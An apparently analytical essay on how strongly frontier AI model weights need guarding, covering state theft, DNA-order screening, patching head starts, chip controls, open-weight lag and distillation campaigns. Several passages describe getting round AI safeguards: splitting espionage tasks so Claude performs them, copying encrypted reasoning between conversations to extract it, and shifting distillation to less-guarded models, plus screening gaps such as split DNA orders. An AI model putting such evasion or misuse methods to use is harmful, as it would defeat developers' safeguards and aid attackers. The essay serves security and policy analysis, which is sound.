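The exemption makes sense because Anthropic wants to prevent catastrophic misuse of a stolen model, even by a top-tier state. If two countries run equally powerful models under the same enforced precautions, one stealing the other's model adds little to the risk of catastrophe. The exemption would make no sense if the aim were to deny rivals a lead, since a country can obey every safety rule and still want to overtake its rival.

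The two goals overlap again if a lead becomes large enough. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which a sudden change in the balance of power might cause even if both countries followed the rules.

The exemption would be safe only if the regime covered secret government projects as well as companies. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would be unlikely to declare it, so inspectors would need a way to find it. Each member would also have to guard its models against everyone outside the regime. Otherwise a terrorist group could steal from the least careful member.

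The number of members matters too. Suppose three states can carry out OC5 operations and another twenty can carry out OC4 operations. If the three strongest join, the other members no longer need SL5 to stop them, but they still need SL4 because of the other twenty. An agreement among superpowers could therefore save developers the expense of SL5, the most expensive level of protection, but not that of SL4. If one of the three later left, developers that had never prepared for SL5 might need years to reach it.

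### Does a secure lead make anyone safer?

The best safety argument for denying rivals a lead is that a developer with a secure lead can slow down without losing it. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay highly capable models, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If a rival state stole such a model and could use it, Anthropic might have to choose between continuing at full speed and falling behind.

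This argument requires the leader to use its lead for caution. Karnofsky (2026) led the development of Anthropic's current policy, but in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says he does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly by itself because of this sort of policy. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which competitors would all be better off if they held back together. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity.

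If Karnofsky is right, keeping China from obtaining a model gives an American developer little time unless its American competitors also hold back. A developer six months ahead of the best Chinese company but one month ahead of another American company can pause for only about a month before its American rival catches up.

The opposite worry is that trying to deny rivals a lead intensifies the race. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a US congressional commission's proposal for a government project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They expect that China would see the site by satellite and would not wait passively for US dominance. They fear that governments under such pressure might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting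 the atmosphere at three in a million.

This is a strong argument against an open bid for dominance. It counts against guarding weights only if rivals see the security as part of such a bid. They might well if the government moved every leading researcher to a sealed compound in the desert. A company protecting its most valuable property is less likely to alarm them. Theft can speed up a race too, because a leader that expects each new model to be stolen has less reason to spend time making it safe.

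Others object that denying rivals a lead concentrates power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could support a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove, and they would prefer several responsible states to have powerful AI. But Multiplier CG fears that a state could use a stolen model to set up the same kind of regime. Theft would be the lesser evil only if the leader were likely to abuse its lead and the thief would restrain it better than voters, courts and competitors could. If the thief were an authoritarian government, the result might be two dangerous powers.

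The objection is more convincing when applied to people inside the company. The better a developer keeps outsiders away from its strongest model, the more power it leaves with the few people who control that model. Anthropic recommends internal controls that would bind even the chief executive. These would limit how insiders could abuse a lead, without letting a foreign intelligence service copy the weights.

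Delaney traces much of the disagreement to three judgements: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the US. Testing a model can't settle these, so a developer has no special authority to decide that its country needs a lead. A developer can much more easily decide that a model is too dangerous to let a careless or hostile government steal, and that judgement is enough to justify SL4 for some cyber and research models.

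## How far can defences elsewhere lower the protection a model needs?

Defences elsewhere can lower the protection a model needs when its likely misusers are amateurs or criminals, because such people depend on suppliers and machines that others control. These defences help much less when a major state would itself use the stolen model. In 2026, most of them were also too incomplete to replace SL4.

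Stolen weights do harm only if the thief's later steps succeed. A thief who wants a biological weapon still has to get the materials, make the weapon and release it. One using a cyber model needs to find computers with unpatched flaws, and one using a research model needs chips to run experiments. A downstream defence is any measure outside the developer that makes one of these steps fail or limits the damage afterwards. Some of these defences rely on a physical chokepoint, which is a scarce material or machine that the thief cannot do without.

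Google already uses this reasoning for cyber models. It also recommends only SL2+ for models that can manipulate people at scale, partly because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

In the formula for expected harm, a barrier that stops a share *b* of the harm reduces the marginal harm from *m* to (1 − *b*) × *m*. For the invented weapons-lab model, moving from SL2 to SL4 prevented about 302 units of harm and cost 50. A barrier would have to stop about 83 percent of the harm before the move stopped being worthwhile, because the remaining 17 percent of 302 is roughly 50.

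Two barriers that each stop 60 percent would be enough if they were independent, since together they would let through only 16 percent (40 percent of 40 percent). But barriers are rarely independent, because a team skilled enough to get past one is more likely than most to get past the other.

### When a barrier counts

A developer should count a barrier only if it already works, covers the attacker in question and will last for as long as the stolen model is dangerous.

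Only barriers already in place should lower the protection a model needs. SL4 takes years to build, and a barrier that governments have announced might be ready by then, but a state could steal the model first. Average coverage can also mislead, because attackers look for the gaps. A rule that binds 95 percent of suppliers does little to stop an attacker who knows which suppliers it doesn't cover.

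The barrier has to last because nobody can recall stolen weights. A barrier with a 10 percent chance of lapsing each year has about a 41 percent chance of lapsing within five years.

Developers also have a financial reason to give outside barriers generous credit, because they save money on security while someone else maintains the barrier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* supports the idea but points out that suppliers, not AI developers, would bear most of the cost. The proposal may still be good, but someone other than the developer should judge how much model security the screening replaces.

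### Screening DNA orders

Researchers often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA. An amateur with a stolen model might get excellent instructions and still fail to obtain the DNA.

In the US, screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government revised the guidance in 2023 and made screening a condition of research funding, then cancelled that requirement in mid-2025. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a new framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House science office because it was still unclear whether the framework existed.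 A developer that relied on the requirement in 2024 would have lost it within about a year.

The new policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and report the orders they flag. Except for limited offline use, benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

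These rules are much stronger than voluntary guidance, but they do not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. As of November, according to NTI, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a similar one in the House.

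*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, includes several experts' criticisms of new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that people could avoid screening by ordering short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many benchtop machines are already in use, that the policy applies only in the US, and that people can alter DNA without making it from scratch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must test the screening systems, but its funding for this is uncertain.

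About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening so they can keep selling to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home has little reason to follow American rules.

Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, warns that those who don't may win the orders that others delay or turn down. Gammack is an executive at a DNA supplier and so has an interest in rules that bind cheaper competitors, but NTI reports that the preamble to the new policy includes the same complaint.

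The protection that screening gives is hard to estimate. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target covers only the suppliers that screen, meeting both would mean that more than 72 percent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order.

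Even if the world reached these targets, screening might stop far fewer than 72 percent of attackers, because an attacker refused by one supplier can try another. The table is based on the assumptions that attackers choose suppliers at random and that suppliers decide independently. The figure for the chance of an arrest is invented.

| What happens after a refusal | Share of attackers who eventually get the DNA |
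|---|---|
| The attacker gives up | 28% |
| The attacker tries up to five suppliers in total | 81% |
| The attacker keeps trying, but each refusal has a 50% chance of leading to an arrest | 44% |

Reporting suspicious orders can therefore matter as much as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are careless, because an attacker who knew could go straight to one. None of the three cases reaches the 83 percent that the hypothetical weapons-lab model would need, although a less harmful model could need less.

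Screening does little against a state that can make its own DNA. It is also weakest against novel weapons. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the databases. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that help with novel weapons. Screening is better suited to known agents, and Google and Anthropic already recommend less than SL4 for models that help with those.

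### Materials, early detection and vaccines

Governments also control some of the materials for weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, restricts listed toxic chemicals and some of their ingredients. In the US, laboratories must register with the government before keeping certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. These controls make it harder for amateurs to get materials, but a novel weapon may not need anything on the lists, and a government that wants a weapon can ignore its own rules.

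Early detection and vaccines can help against a biological weapon no matter who made it, including a state. Hospitals can look for unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can search wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks earlier means the response begins with an eighth as many infections.

New vaccines are a slow defence. Regulators first authorised COVID-19 vaccines almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was fast by historical standards. A stockpile would be faster, but only against agents that somebody had anticipated. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

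Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons, develop policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. This could lead to a useful defence, but governments would still have to build it. Until they do, the plan does not justify giving a model less protection than SL4.

### Patching and early access

If a developer gives software companies early access to a cyber model, they can start repairing flaws before anyone steals it. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview while it worked with others to secure critical software. OpenAI planned to give defenders more access to less restricted versions of Astra through a programme called Daybreak.

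The weights have to be secure during this head start, because a state that stole the model as soon as training ended could look for flaws at the same time as the defenders.

The head start may have to be quite long. Suppose, using an invented rate, that defenders repair 10 percent of the remaining flaws each week. After 17 weeks they will have repaired 83 percent of them. But if each target began with ten flaws, and an attacker needed only one to get in, about 84 percent of targets would still be vulnerable. It would take about 38 weeks to repair every flaw in 83 percent of the targets.

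Some attacks need several flaws in sequence, so fixing any one of them would block the attack. But new software keeps adding flaws. The number of flaws defenders have found or fixed is therefore a poor measure of how much harm early access prevents. It would be more useful to test how many real targets an unrestricted copy of the model can still break into.

Open-weight releases can leave defenders very little time. The developer of Mistral Large 4, a French model, promotes it partly for cyber defence and gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company offered a preview through its servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In those 23 days, defenders working at the invented rate would have repaired only 29 percent of the flaws.

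Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but anyone with the weights can remove these refusals, so they do not count as a downstream defence.

Early access also does little for a water company whose old equipment no longer has a supplier to patch it. If a state would mainly attack targets like that, early access for large software companies does not justify lowering the model's security level.

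### What it takes to run a stolen model

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, are the main physical chokepoint for research and strategic use. Leading American developers do not usually publish the size of their models, but Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token. Gerke's *Large 4* reported 49 billion active parameters when the preview came out, which would reduce the computation by about 6 percent.

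The model contains 128 groups of parameters called experts and uses four of them plus one shared expert at each step. Different tokens use different experts, so the computer normally has to keep all 1.05 trillion parameters in memory, even though it calculates with only about 5 percent of them at a time.

The memory this takes depends on how precisely the computer stores each number. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 gigabytes. Storing them at 4 bits halves this, usually with some loss of quality. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, lists 141 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H200 accelerator and 192 for the newer B200. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a memory calculator for the previous model, treats about 90 percent of a chip's memory as usable.

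| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Room left on eight H200s | Room left on eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,100 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 1,050 GB | Does not fit | 332 GB |
| 4 bits | 525 GB | 490 GB | 857 GB |

The rest of the example uses 8-bit storage on groups of eight B200s. All the examples that Mistral publishes with the model also use eight accelerators.

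A cluster of 10,000 accelerators can therefore hold 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 copies. This assumes every chip works and none are set aside for other jobs.

Each copy can serve several users at once but needs memory for each conversation. This memory is 352 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 3, according to ApX. If the new model needs the same, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 35 gigabytes, so one copy has room for nine. The whole cluster could hold about 11,000 such conversations, each of which might be an AI agent's work on a long task. It could hold about 150,000 conversations of about 8,000 tokens.

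If each active parameter takes two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, then each token takes 2 × 52 billion = 104 billion operations, ignoring the extra work of referring back to earlier tokens. We assume that each accelerator performs 100 trillion useful operations per second, a deliberately low figure because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Eight accelerators then produce 800 trillion ÷ 104 billion, or about 7,700 tokens per second, and the 1,250 copies together produce about 9.6 million. Long conversations would probably be slower, because the chips would have to read more from memory for each token.

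Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. According to Gerke, Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips to train the model, 475 times as many as it takes to run one copy. A shortage of chips is therefore a much greater obstacle to building a model than to using a stolen one.

### Which thieves would a shortage of chips stop?

A shortage of chips would not stop a small group that only wanted advice. Renting eight accelerators would cost $960 a day at an assumed price of $5 each per hour. A group with $10,000, RAND's upper limit for an OC2 operation, could rent them for ten days. It could also spread that time over several months, since a novice might need only dozens of answers.

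The group might not need AI chips. At 4 bits, the active parameters take up 26 gigabytes, which the computer has to read from memory for every token. If a large ordinary server with enough memory could read 300 gigabytes per second, it could produce at most about 11 tokens per second. Half that speed would be about as fast as most people read, although users would have to wait for a model that reasons at length before answering. Chip controls are therefore a poor reason to lower the security of a model that helps with weapons.

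A frontier model could be much larger than Mistral Large 4. If it were ten times as large in every respect, each copy would need 80 accelerators, which would cost $9,600 a day to rent. That price would exclude many amateurs, but perhaps not a well-funded criminal group. A thief could also train a smaller model on the stolen model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model might be good enough for one job.

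A chip shortage is a greater obstacle to uses that need many copies of the model. If a country gave the model to ten million office workers, and one in twenty were using it at any moment, it would need to run 500,000 short conversations at once, which takes about 33,000 accelerators. An intelligence agency could do a great deal with 1,000 accelerators. The shortage would therefore limit the economic benefit of a theft much more than its value for spying or cyberattacks.

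The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it announced limits on remote access to them. These controls can reduce how many copies of a stolen model a Chinese organisation runs, but they have not kept Chinese developers from training strong models. Mistral acknowledges in its documentation that open models from China score higher than its Large 4 on one widely used index, news.at reports. Developers that can train such models almost certainly have enough chips to run a stolen one.

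Export controls also have less effect over time, because a country that steals a model's weights can keep them until it has bought, smuggled in or made enough chips. A government could also relax the controls in the meantime, for instance as part of a trade deal. This matters less for lead denial, because a stolen model may lose most of its strategic value within months, before the thief can build new data centres.

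A shortage of chips would keep criminal groups and small states from running the experiments that make a stolen research model dangerous, but it would not stop the major powers. It can therefore greatly reduce the number of dangerous thieves without lowering the level of security the model needs.

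## Is guarding the weights worthwhile if the capability can be had another way?

Guarding the weights is worthwhile as long as the model can do something that a state couldn't get more easily elsewhere. In 2026 that was usually the case for some months after the model was finished. A state can download an open-weight model, train its own model on a closed model's answers, use a closed model through its public service, or steal the know-how to build a similar one. None of these routes gives the state everything that a copy of the newest model would, but each weakens the case for at least one trigger.

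### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of around three months for October 2025, so open models were not catching up overall.

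In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so these estimates don't show that the gap has widened since July.

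Once anyone can download a model with a given capability, guarding other models with that capability prevents little harm. The lag before an open-weight model catches up therefore limits how long protecting each capability matters. Suppose a state steals the hypothetical weapons-lab model on the day it is finished and uses it to do 50 units of harm a month for 20 months, for the same total of 1,000 units as in the original example. After an equally good open-weight model comes out, the state could do the same harm without the theft.

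| Months until an open-weight model is as good | Harm the theft adds | Harm prevented by moving from SL2 to SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 units | 32 units |
| 4 | 200 units | 62 units |
| 7 | 350 units | 107 units |
| 20 or more | 1,000 units | 302 units |

If the move costs 50 units, it is worthwhile with a lag of four months but not with a lag of two.

The published lag probably understates how long a stolen model would stay ahead of open models. The lag is measured between public releases, but a state could steal a model before its release. If the developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models catch up four months after the release, a state that steals it at the start of internal use has a seven-month lead. The tests used to measure the lag may also overrate open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found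 that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago closed models were at the level of today's open ones from how long open models will take to reach today's closed ones. Epoch and AISI measure the first, but a developer deciding how long to guard a model needs the second. If open models were four months behind and improved half as fast as closed ones, they would take eight months to reach the level of today's closed models. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the recent jump in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

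An average can hide large differences between tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of building an attack. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Guarding a closed model does not keep that ability from anyone.

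Open-weight models do most to weaken the case for the weapons trigger, at least when the feared users are amateurs. An amateur needs a certain amount of help to make a known weapon, and once an open model gives that help, stealing a closed one adds much less. Hackers face defenders who keep improving, so an older open model is a poorer substitute for the newest closed one. But AISI tested only hacking, and open models could lag closed ones by a quite different amount in biology. Open models also can't substitute for a model that can replace a world-leading weapons specialist until one of them can do the same.

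### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gives a rival part of a closed model's ability without access to the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By October it had accused seven, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's figures for five of the seven.

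| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Up to February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Up to February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

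Anthropic identified the first three companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

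*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot too. The operators wanted the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. One method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and ask the model to transcribe it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people at Moonshot but couldn't tell whether one group was behind all of it.

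The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, said distillation was the core of those companies' development strategy, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the two accusers' server logs. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and it describes later claims about Astra as unverified. Still, two rival developers and three government agencies have described similar campaigns, so there is little doubt that large-scale copying happens, though it is much less clear how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from it.

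Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation might let a company get close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. Distillation probably wouldn't make up for a tenfold shortage, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face. The gains can be much larger for a company that wants only one narrow ability.

Epoch also reports that distilled copies perform worse than the original model, especially when they are small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics test, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Copies may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that need broad factual knowledge. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also has to learn by trial and error, so the copier still needs its own large-scale training.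 A thief who had the original weights would avoid both the loss in performance and the extra training.

The developer's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over to a copied model. If the copier publishes its model, terrorists and criminals can use abilities the original developer tried to keep from them. Anthropic says Zhipu copied hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. US government testers later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

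But a company that trains its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, can learn only from the answers it can get. Zhipu first tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, then moved to an older Claude model and another company's model when the safeguards made this harder. It could not have copied an unreleased model this way. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced distillation by 90 to 99 percent, but that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them. If such defences hold, stealing weights becomes more attractive to companies that have relied on distillation.

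Distillation matters most for general strategic value, because it copies the broad usefulness that makes a model economically valuable. The companies Anthropic described in February wanted skills such as coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. A developer that guards its weights at SL4 to preserve a national lead will still lose part of that lead if it sells unlimited answers without checking who its customers are.

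### Using the public service

A state may not need its own copy of a model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The group divided its attacks into smaller tasks, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not how much more the group achieved than it would have with its own hackers and an open-weight model.

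A government can still get access to a model that isn't sold in its country. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but other firms resell access through networks of false accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Moonshot also secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic believes that one of those customers was affiliated with the Chinese military and wanted to analyse video surveillance of a particular person.

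Public access weakens the case for the cyber trigger more than for the other triggers, since a state that can already hack with the hosted model gains less from stealing it. But the developer can watch for such use and stop it, as Anthropic did in 2025, and can reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for vetted customers, as OpenAI did with Astra. Jailbreaks can get around some of these limits, as they can with limits on weapons help. A state therefore gains more from stealing the weights when the developer controls its public service better.

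Rivals can use the public service for AI research too. Infobae reports that Alibaba, besides copying Claude, used it to build training systems and study new model designs. If a future model could automate most AI research, its developer could keep it off the market, and a rival would have to steal it or build its own.

### Stealing the know-how

A state with enough chips could also steal the methods for building a model, which RAND's Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after training, and run it more efficiently. From 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result.

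Insights are harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep its weights in one guarded facility, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Insights can also be very short. The experts RAND consulted said that the main idea behind the transformer, the design that most modern language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for years, but it does nothing to stop the theft of an idea that fits in a few sentences.

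RAND identified 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. The experts thought even amateurs could use many of the human methods, partly because employees may accidentally give secrets away in conversation.

To match the five attacker classes, RAND defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each limits more strictly how much any one person or computer system knows:

- **ISL1 and ISL2** mostly require good ordinary security, including giving people only the information they need for their work.
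- **ISL3** adds formal classification of secrets, programmes against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers.
- **ISL4 and ISL5** could require isolated, shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

Protecting insights at the highest levels would probably disrupt research more than protecting weights at the same levels, because researchers need to discuss ideas far more often than they need to copy a model. RAND therefore accepts that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

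A company that did this would still be protecting something valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. Using it also takes time: in Epoch AI's example, a training run lasts three months, and the leader moves further ahead during the run even if the rival knew the method from the start. Rivals usually also have to find out what works. Working from limited public information, a small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins.

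Theft of know-how matters most for the automation of AI research. A state that steals only the weights of an automated researcher can use it immediately, while one that steals only the method may be able to train its own some months later. The method may also improve every model the state builds after that. SL4 for the weights can delay a well-equipped rival, but a developer that wants to keep its lead for longer has to protect its know-how too. The publicly known espionage cases against AI companies already involve know-how rather than weights.

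### If comparable models have weaker protection

Google says it may recommend less security when comparable public models are less protected. This caveat also covers its thresholds for AI research, so in principle it could apply even to the SL4 recommendation for full automation.

The caveat is convincing when the comparable model is open-weight, because a state can download it. If the other model is closed, the state still has to steal it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a state's attempt to steal either one succeeds 80 percent of the time at SL2 and 20 percent of the time at SL4. The table shows the chance that the state steals at least one model if it tries to steal both and the attempts are independent.

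| Protection of the two models | Chance that the state gets at least one |
|---|---|
| Both at SL2 | 96% |
| One at SL2, the other at SL4 | 84% |
| Both at SL4 | 36% |

The first company to move to SL4 reduces the chance by 12 percentage points, and the second reduces it by another 48. Each company would therefore prefer the other to go first, even though the two moves together reduce the chance by 60 points. This is a reason for companies to agree on a date for raising security, or for a government to set one, rather than a good reason for all of them to stay at SL2.

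### What a few months are worth

The best reply to all these objections is that the newest model is, by definition, better than anything a state can download, and that a few months with it may be decisive. This reply is stronger for some capabilities than for others.

The case for guarding the weights is weakest for help with known biological weapons. An amateur who could start a pandemic four months from now is nearly as dangerous as one who could do so today. SL4 would help only if governments used the extra months to improve defences, or if developers agreed not to publish weights with the same capability. Without such an agreement, limits on open-weight releases would probably prevent more harm than stronger protection for closed models.

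For hacking, a delay of a few months can matter a great deal because it gives defenders a head start. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models this way. For general strategic value, whether a few months matter depends on what the model can do.

The reply is strongest for the automation of AI research. If AI research doubles in pace, four months bring as much progress as eight did before. Epoch AI thinks leading companies may use their best models to speed up their own research more than rivals can, which could widen their lead even if their advantage in computing power stayed the same. Open-weight models might then fall further behind just as the theft of a model that can automate research became most dangerous. A state that relied on downloading open-weight models would fall behind too, while one that stole the leading model and had enough chips could keep up.

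## Can a trigger work if developers cannot yet meet it?

A trigger can work before developers can provide the security it calls for, but only if crossing it leads them to do something within their power, such as starting construction or removing the model from most of their servers. If the only choices are SL4 by next year or an indefinite pause, a company in a close race will probably drop the rule. Anthropic dropped its own such rule in February 2026, before declaring that any model had reached the relevant thresholds.

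### What has to start years ahead

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. It may not be ready before 2028 or 2029, partly because some measures in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues take so long to put in place.

The building rules come from the US government's standards for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets. They include shielding to block the radio signals that computers give off, and entrances that stop an intruder from following an employee in. A developer needs to follow fewer of these rules to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys than to also prevent sabotage and the theft of research secrets.

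Suitable chips may take even longer than suitable buildings. Under the draft, data stays encrypted until it is inside the AI chip, and the chip can refuse access to the computer that hosts it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers don't try to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations to extract data. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them while the makers are still designing the chip. The developer could instead run only programs checked for leaks, both separately and in combination, but that would make its software more complicated.

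More money may not solve every problem. The draft requires developers to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, using software and human reviewers. If a model trained on 10 trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute during working hours would need more than 300,000 years to read them, so software would have to do nearly all the screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available software can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether research will produce anything better.

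### What it would cost

Lost sales and research time could cost a developer more than the buildings would. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so it can't serve customers. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's essay about Anthropic's current policy, claimed that a developer that kept its weights out of every internet-connected data centre would have to close its consumer product and lose 99 percent of its income.

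That figure is a rough guess, and a developer could avoid most of the loss by reserving SL5 for models it uses only internally. This may become easier to afford as developers approach full automation of AI research, when Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a model's economic value to come from internal research and less from sales.

SL5 would still slow the research. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates continually. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that distant sites might exchange them once a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought building state-proof infrastructure would halt a company's frontier training for months, if not years.

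Whether a developer has to halt training depends largely on when it starts building the new site. If it builds while it continues to train models at the old site, it may lose only some staff time and money. If it waits for the trigger, it has to stop training until the new site is ready. A one-year halt sets progress back as much as a 10 percent slowdown lasting ten years.

### Karnofsky's case against the old thresholds

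Under its earlier policies, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, but Karnofsky says people generally understood that its higher thresholds, for weapons and automated research, would require protection against state-backed attackers.

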